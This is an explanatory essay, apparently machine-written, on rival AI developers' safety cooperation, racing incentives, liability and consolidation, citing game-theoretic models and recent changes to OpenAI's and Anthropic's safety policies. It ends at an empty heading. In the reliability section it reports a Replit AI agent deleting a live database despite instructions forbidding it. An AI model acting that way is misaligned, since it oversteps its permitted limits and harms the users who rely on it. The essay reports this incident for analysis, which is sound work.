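# Collaboration on AI reliability and safety among major developers, and the risks of consolidation

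## What reliability, collaboration and consolidation mean here

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Each decides how thoroughly to test its models, when to withhold one, and how much to spend on studying why they fail. Collaboration on reliability and safety means that rivals make some of these decisions together, or at least share what they learn. Consolidation means that the number of independent rivals falls or the leaders extend their lead over the rest. The two are discussed together because both weaken competition, though in different ways and with different side effects.

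### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In late 2026 the clearest cases are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. These companies sell subscriptions to chat assistants and charge businesses by the token (a fragment of text, often a short word) for access to the underlying models. Much of their recent revenue comes from programming and from agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits such work with lifting Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

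Most frontier developers keep their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, on servers they control. Open-weight developers publish theirs, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Many of the best-known open-weight developers are Chinese, including Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Zhipu (GLM). Publishing the weights is not enough to make a model open source under the standard definition, which also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which came with that information.

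The best open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. For each leading open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The method ignores models that companies have built but not released, so open models may be further behind the true frontier. Open models are also cheap. According to *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on one test of web page design. The list price of GLM-5.2 was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

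For safety, the important difference between closed and open-weight developers is how much control they keep after releasing a model. A closed developer can watch how customers use its model and can change or withdraw it, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. An agreement among closed developers therefore does not cover a good deal of capable AI.

### Reliability and capability

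Capability is what a system can do, and reliability is how consistently it does what it should across repeated tries and varied conditions. Ordinary test scores don't clearly distinguish the two, and Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test to measure them separately. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that need no expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that, for example, change the names or rearrange the picture. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools.

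Suppose a model gets *c* of its *n* attempts at a question right. Its ordinary accuracy is *c*/*n*. If four of those attempts are drawn at random, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, 4)/C(*n*, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from *n*. The chance that all four are right is C(*c*, 4)/C(*n*, 4). A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on ordinary accuracy, 100% on the "at least one" measure and 33% on the "all four" measure. The strictest score multiplies the "all four" figures for the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that all sixteen attempts are right. A model that got five out of six right on every question would have a family score of about 1%.

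The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all sixteen answers had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Small gaps between models widened on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. The order of the models also changed. Claude Fable 5.2, which tops the capability index that Raschka used, came ninth on the strict measure with 73.7%, and refusals and cut-off answers explain only about three points of its shortfall.

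Kelly and colleagues trace about half of the average shortfall to questions that a model got right only some of the time, which is inconsistency in the everyday sense. Asking again can help with those. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, where asking again doesn't help. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Models from different companies also shared some weaknesses. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

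These results show that a model can have a skill and still fail to apply it dependably, and that headline accuracy conceals the size of this gap. The 86% figure is not an error rate for daily use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, a lower score than the best models achieved, and nobody tested the volunteers over sixteen attempts.

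Reliability matters even more for agents, because an error at one step can spoil everything after it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide an agent's reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with a reworded request or a broken tool. Predictability is whether its stated confidence tracks its success. Safety, defined deliberately narrowly, is how bad the damage is when it fails. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, the researchers found that accuracy rose while overall reliability barely changed, and that the leading companies' models were all similarly reliable. They interpret this as an industry-wide plateau.

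That reading may already be out of date for simpler work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 got 49.7% on the strict measure and its successor got 73.7%, and the models differ widely. But the two studies tested different things, and single questions are much easier than long tasks in messy software, so the newer result is not good evidence that agents have improved as fast.

### Safety and external harm

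Reliability is one part of safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call a system safe if it reliably works as intended, and secure if it is hard to misuse or subvert. They are also concerned about wider harms, such as job losses or military escalation, that may follow even when nothing malfunctions. A model that helped every user who asked to break into a hospital's network would be reliable but dangerous. Safety work therefore includes the testing, research, security and oversight meant to prevent harm from an AI system, and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project.

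An average also gives little information about severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In an average, a misplaced comma and a deleted database both count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compute safety separately, as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and keep it out of their overall reliability score. This safety score can still hide differences in severity. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach (severity 0.25 on their scale) in 4% of tasks, though few hospitals or banks would regard the two as equivalent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic.

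External harm, which economists call a negative externality, is harm to anyone who is not the developer's customer. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a brake fault. The fault endangered the people in the cars, who could at least have chosen another make, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say. Similarly, a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and a business that followed it could have wronged workers or customers who had never used the chatbot. Bystanders can't put pressure on a developer by taking their money elsewhere, as customers can, so they depend on the law, a regulator or the developer's conscience to protect them.

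### Forms of collaboration

Rival developers can work together in several ways, which differ in how much each company gives up. Sharing information requires the least. For example, companies can warn one another about a newly discovered way to bypass a model's safeguards. Joint research requires more, because companies commit staff and money to a common problem and may have to reveal something about how their systems work.

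Common standards commit each participant to certain practices in its own operations. A current example is the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies taking part as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

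A stronger form of collaboration than a shared standard is common enforcement, in which companies let a shared body inspect them and penalise those that fall short. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations comes close to this in the US nuclear industry by inspecting plants and spreading good practice among their operators. The most ambitious form is an agreed limit on development, such as a pacing agreement, in which developers promise not to raise the capability of their models faster than a set rate. Public calls in September 2026 to slow AI development made this more than a theoretical option.

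These forms of collaboration require different amounts of trust. Askell and colleagues think low exposure is one of the conditions that favour cooperation, meaning that a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not. A developer has low exposure when it passes on a warning about a security flaw. But a developer that stops a training run could lose its market position if a competitor secretly continues, so it will want strong evidence of what the competitor is doing. Success with shared research is therefore weak evidence that the same companies could keep to a limit on development.

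### Consolidation and concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold a market or a resource. Consolidation is the process that increases concentration, whether through mergers, investments, exits or faster growth by the largest companies. Counting companies only partly measures concentration, because computing power, customers and capability can each become concentrated while the number of developers stays the same. Measures based on market share also depend on which of these is counted.

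Capability and customers have lately moved apart. On the ranking that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four open, so the very top still belonged to closed developers. Usage was more spread out. Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's developer interface at the end of March. (The dates differ by several months, so the comparison flatters Fireworks somewhat.)

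AI products that appear different can also share an origin. 凤凰网 reports that developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. A flaw in Qwen could appear in many of them, even though no merger took place and the market appears to be flourishing when measured by the number of products. Computing power can create a similar dependence, since two developers with separate owners and customers may rent from the same data centre and go offline together.

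### The central tension

The case for cooperation assumes that a company may want to be careful but fear being the only one that is. If rivals can assure one another that none will skimp on testing, each can test more without being alone in doing so. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, believe that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk if they had this assurance.

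The same assurance can also serve to protect established companies from new competitors. A requirement for outside audits and board-level oversight gives a cautious developer some confidence in its competitors, but a company with billions in revenue can meet it far more easily than a newcomer with none. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the September accord legal force. If it did, later entrants would have to satisfy terms that six established companies had accepted first. It is just as reasonable to worry that such terms require too little of anyone. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

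Restrictions on open-weight models show the conflict of interest clearly. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading developers' profit margins. Restrictions would relieve that fear, but they would also address a real hazard, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been released. The leading developers could sincerely support restrictions on safety grounds and still profit from them, so the design of a rule is more informative than their motives. A rule that applies only above a certain level of dangerous capability would not affect most newcomers, whereas a flat licence fee would burden the smallest of them most, however harmless their models.

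## Why competing developers may spend too little on safety

A developer that considers only its own profit has two separate reasons to do less safety work than the public would want. It bears only part of the harm a failure would cause, so it undervalues precautions even without competitors. A rival may also release a product and take its customers while it is still testing. An agreement among rivals can address the fear of losing customers, but it gives them no reason to protect bystanders.

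### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers separates the two causes. Two developers compete for a market worth 100, and each earns 50 if both test their models fully. A developer that shortens its tests reaches customers sooner and wins an amount *g* from a rival that tests fully. If both shorten their tests, they still split the market evenly. Each developer that shortens its tests also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that costs each developer 100 and the public 900.

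Shortening tests adds 10 (10% of 100) to a developer's own expected losses. If its rival tests fully, a developer that shortens its tests earns 50 + *g* − 10, which is more than 50 whenever *g* exceeds 10. If its rival shortens its tests, a developer that still tests fully loses *g* in sales and another 10 in expected accident losses, so it earns 40 − *g*. If it shortens its tests too, it keeps half the market and faces expected accident losses of 20, so it earns 30. A developer therefore earns more by shortening its tests whenever *g* exceeds 10, whatever its rival does.

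With *g* at 20, one developer's expected earnings are:

| | Rival tests fully | Rival shortens tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 50 | 20 |
| Developer shortens tests | 60 | 30 |

Both developers shorten their tests and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public has an expected loss of 180.

Even without a race, developers may spend too little on safety because outsiders bear some of the harm. Suppose customers never switch, so *g* is zero, but shorter tests save a developer 30 in costs. It will shorten them, because its own expected loss is only 10. An agreement between the two developers wouldn't help, because each shortened test programme saves 30 and adds only 20 to their combined expected loss. Neither company counts the public's expected loss of 90 per programme. A pact between rivals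 can therefore end the race for customers and still leave safety well below the level the public would choose.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much each of the two causes contributes. In its model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research during a period when AI comes to automate AI research. A catastrophe at any one ruins all three. If a common rule set their pace, the companies would accept another month of delay if it cut cumulative hazard (roughly, the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company would require a cut of about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 points reflect the cost of waiting for profits, 0.5 arise because the company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 7.5 come from the contest for the market.

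The two causes multiply each other's effects, although the contest looks dominant on those figures. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to that hazard. With both causes present, companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research. That share falls to 0.33% without the contest and to 3.1% without the neglect of shared hazard. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the 50% figure, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario. If that chance is 25% instead, the contest explains 44% of the extra risk from racing on average, compared with 65% in the main case. The split between the causes is therefore very uncertain, but the finding that they reinforce each other seems sound.

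### Liability for harm to the public

The law can change the choice by making a developer pay for the public's losses. If a developer owes the public the full 900 whenever its shortened tests cause an accident, its expected cost of shortening them rises from 10 to 100. It can win at most its rival's 50, so it never gains by shortening them. Partial liability may be enough. If *g* is 20, the developer tests fully once it owes more than a ninth of the public's loss.

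This works only if the developer can pay. Suppose it would have only 60 left after an accident. Its expected liability then falls from 90 to 6 and its total cost of shortening is 16, so shortening is again the cheaper choice. Raising the public's loss from 900 to 9,000 would make no difference, because the developer would still pay only 60.

In the Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. US law already applies this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. Weil accepts that strict liability stops working for the largest harms, because an award for a million deaths would bankrupt the company and leave it no financial reason to avoid even greater damage. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts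 add punitive damages after a smaller accident, to charge for the catastrophe that the same conduct had risked. In the game, suppose shortened tests also add 30 percentage points to the chance of a small accident, and a court takes the developer's 60 each time one happens. That adds 18 to the expected cost of shortening, which is enough to restore full testing.

Punitive damages work only if small accidents come first, and Weil, writing for the legal research institute LawAI, concedes that some of the worst dangers may not be preceded by any. A court also could not sensibly hold a developer liable for what happens when its new model prompts rivals to hurry, so liability does not address that part of the race.

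Insurance has a similar gap. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that expectation does not extend to catastrophic losses. The paper favours strict but limited liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. A limit should make such accidents easier to insure, but it also weakens the deterrent. In the game, with *g* at 20, the developer does better with short tests under any limit below 100.

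### *Racing to the Precipice*

The two-developer game fixes the reward for haste, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets it depend on how capable the competitors are and how much they dislike losing to one another. In this model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

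In this model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much the race depends on skill. When μ is low, a team can overtake its rivals by cutting precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. The expected gain is therefore about *se*ε/μ. But the team is also less likely to succeed in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

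When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks with safety because they have little chance of winning safely. When every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two. If the leader's probability of avoiding disaster is *s*, the second team must lower its own to *s* − Δ to overtake, which is also its expected payoff from doing so. If it holds back, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is not worth it as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

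The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a race of five than in a race of two. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

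Less intuitively, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. When μ is 2, two bitter rivals take full precautions if they know nothing about anyone's capability, but run a 42% risk if they know everyone's. Total ignorance is never worse than private or public knowledge, but either of those can be worse than the other, as the third row shows. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

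This is sometimes a reason to keep secret how close a company is to its rivals. It is not a reason to hide safety research or safety test results, because the information in the model concerns only capability. The model also assumes that teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another. Later models that drop this assumption reach a different conclusion.

### Conditions for cooperation

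Askell and colleagues ask what would make it rational for a developer to maintain safety work when it can't be sure that others will. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival cooperating. Write *a* for its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each term corresponds to a condition that favours cooperation:

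- High trust: *p* is high.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation (*a*) is worth a lot.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone (*b*) loses little.
- Low advantage: a company that exploits a careful rival (*c*) gains little.
- Shared downside: mutual defection (*d*) is bad for everyone.

In the two-developer game with *g* at 20, trust alone doesn't make full testing the better choice. The expected payoff is 20 + 30*p* from testing fully and 30 + 30*p* from shortening tests, so shortening tests is better by 10 even if the rival is certain to be careful. Suppose instead that a company caught shortening its tests loses 15 in reputation, but only when a careful rival makes the contrast obvious. The payoff from exploiting a careful rival then falls from 60 to 45, and testing fully is better if the developer thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Reassurance between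 companies is useful only in this second case, so it makes sense to change the payoffs before working on trust.

Askell and colleagues expect trust between companies to reinforce itself, because a company that shows more trust gives its rival reason to do the same. They also think cooperation is easier when companies interact repeatedly, since one that defects today risks retaliation later. A close race makes cooperation harder because a small shortcut can change who leads. They acknowledge that treating the choice as cooperate-or-defect is a simplification. Real companies can cooperate by degrees, disagree about what they promised, or neglect safety unintentionally.

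### Whether danger restrains rivals

Companies that can observe and respond to each other's moves may hold back on capability out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to raise their capability. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *v* of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

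The result depends on the effective hazard, a single rate summarising the danger of racing from the safety limit. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under restraint by (1 − *v*)(α − β). When the hazard is below that figure, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. When it exceeds (1 − *v*)α, a firm prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so endless racing is not an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α at 2, β at 1 and *v* at one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Both firms would prefer joint restraint, but neither can bring it about alone.

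The two-developer game has the same feature. If each developer's loss from an accident rises from 100 to 250, the expected loss from shortening tests becomes 25. That exceeds a *g* of 20, so both developers test fully. The public's losses don't affect the decision. Danger restrains a profit-seeking developer only to the extent that the developer itself would bear the losses, so it does little to prevent harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

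Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues by contrast that a larger potential catastrophe does not deter companies from deploying a system if it would hurt the company that waits just as much as the company that deploys. Each company then faces the same loss from a catastrophe whether it deploys or its competitor does, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. A larger potential catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy at an expected loss. Tan proposes private liability equal to both companies' combined loss, and an arrangement to share the winner's prize.

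The disagreement is about what happens when one company holds back. Tan assumes that its rival will go ahead regardless and that second place is worth almost nothing, so restraint prevents no harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the leading company lowers the risk immediately and may lead to lasting restraint by both companies. Their assumption fits an accident caused by a fault in one company's product, while Tan's is more accurate for a dangerous capability that several companies are about to reach anyway.

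*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap. When the number of firms passes a critical level, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

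In that model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too. But Gan calculates that if one of three companies almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the same limit binds all three.

The newer models also qualify the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their progress until they deploy it. If progress stays hidden for six months and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Over a middle range of hazards, firms continue to show restraint only if the delay before progress becomes visible is short enough. Knowing a rival's progress helps here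 because each firm can make its own restraint conditional on the other's.

But faster detection is not always better. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, but if they learn quickly, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms moderately trust each other, a small improvement in transparency can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it.

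### Whether safety work costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues build the conflict between safety and speed into their scoring rule, which lowers a team's score for every unit of safety. Askell and colleagues need a weaker assumption, that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. Even that is doubtful for much reliability work, because a fault that makes an agent delete a customer's database is also a commercial defect. If full testing makes a product worth 12 more to its developer in the two-developer game, shortening tests is worthwhile only when *g* exceeds 22, so both developers test fully when *g* is 20. But ordinary customers don't reward a company for withholding a feature because criminals would misuse it. Safety therefore conflicts with speed in some work and does so weakly or not at all in the rest, and a company can be diligent about reliability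 while it neglects misuse.

Better safety methods can also encourage companies to go faster. Gan supposes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay now reduces the risk by less, so they speed up, and the risk falls only to 66%. These figures suggest that shared safety research would still reduce the risk, but by less than if companies didn't speed up.

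The value of speed is uncertain too. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. Askell and colleagues cite work that finds these advantages often outweigh those of moving first, and they present their own argument as an analysis of more pessimistic cases. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months. Such a short lead may be worth little, or it may make the leader more anxious to keep moving.

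### Whether customers reward reliability

In a well-informed market, buyers pay less for a dangerous product and avoid companies with a bad record. This requires customers to recognise the danger, and it works best when they are the ones who would be harmed. With AI, often neither is the case. Askell and colleagues point out that passengers can't judge the safety of aviation software, and that customers have similar difficulty with complex machine learning models. For example, a buyer comparing only test scores would miss the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found behind near-perfect ones.

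Customers can reasonably wait until after a release to learn whether a coding assistant makes frequent small mistakes, but it is dangerous to learn about rare catastrophes that way. Developers may not know the risk either, and an overconfident company will invest too little in safety even if it intends to be careful.

Speed also matters in the pharmaceutical industry, yet drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum level of safety that any competitor can get away with. On this account, competition is harmful mainly where that minimum is low.

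The models also treat companies as caring only about profit. Askell and colleagues don't believe this, since many people in companies care about the effects of their work. They use the assumption as a kind of worst case, and warn that it can become self-fulfilling if companies expect one another to act this way. Staff and customers who value safety could even set off a race to the top, though that depends on how companies behave.

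### Leaders and followers

The models differ on who takes the greater risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities becomes more careful as its lead grows. If teams know only their own capability, the least capable teams cut the most precautions. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium with restraint in which the follower always races to catch up, while the leader may pause and give up its lead. The leader pauses only if safety knowledge is not too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, so it races indefinitely.

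*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants, 338 people in the main analysis, chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

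The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, the rival's last move mattered most, with an unsafe move multiplying the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. After both players had chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when each player's first-round choice was excluded. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment tests the pressure to keep up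 with a rival but does not model harm to other people.

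## What the record shows about competition and safety work

Companies have many more reasons to change their behavior than participants in an experiment do. A developer might shorten its safety tests because it fears a rival, has automated the tests, or has decided that the danger is smaller than it thought, and outsiders see the same result in each case. The clearest evidence of motive comes from companies that cite their competitors when they loosen a rule. Even then, the stated reason may not be the real one, because blaming a rival is more comfortable than admitting to a change of mind.

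### Testing time and late documentation

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company was giving its staff and outside testers days to look for dangers in new models, down from months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that testing revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

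Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can check for known hazards much faster than people can, but they are less useful for finding capabilities that nobody has thought to look for. Testing time fell and insiders blamed competition, but the case doesn't show how long OpenAI would have tested without rivals.

Late or missing safety reports are weaker evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card, which reports the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a comparable document, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company cited competitors, and a late document doesn't prove that the tests were late. But outsiders could not check Google's tests during the first weeks of public use, when checking would have been most useful.

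### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. The revised version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

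The clause explicitly allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in response to competitors, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. The reasoning is respectable, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by withholding the same help.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several developers follow it. If one misjudges a model and releases it with weak safeguards, a second may relax its own in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a similar process in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

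### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-documented case is Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

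Anthropic first narrowed one of those levels. On 14 May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that their security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a technical reason: the weapons threats in question involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on any topic) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This reason does not concern competitors, and their influence is only a guess, though the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

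The change of 24 February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic separated the safeguards it will adopt regardless of what others do from a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the second list unilaterally, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

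In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might find the safeguards at higher levels impossible to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

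Elsewhere the company put more emphasis on competition. One executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeats, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Even the third reason in the announcement depends partly on competition. A company that promises to wait for an impossible safeguard has promised to stop indefinitely, which is so damaging because its competitors would keep going.

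Anthropic cited competition as a reason for changing the rule. It expected to lose ground if it ever had to pause, though it did not report that it had already paused and lost ground. The simple race models predict that a careful company will behave this way.

Not everyone accepts the explanation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider its commitments broken. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in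 September 2026, saying that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety.

Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is also open to dispute, since such a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model. But that calculation leaves out the case that worries Anthropic, in which a careful company gives up the lead to a careless one. Anthropic's argument depends on its being substantially more careful than its competitors.

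### What Anthropic promises now

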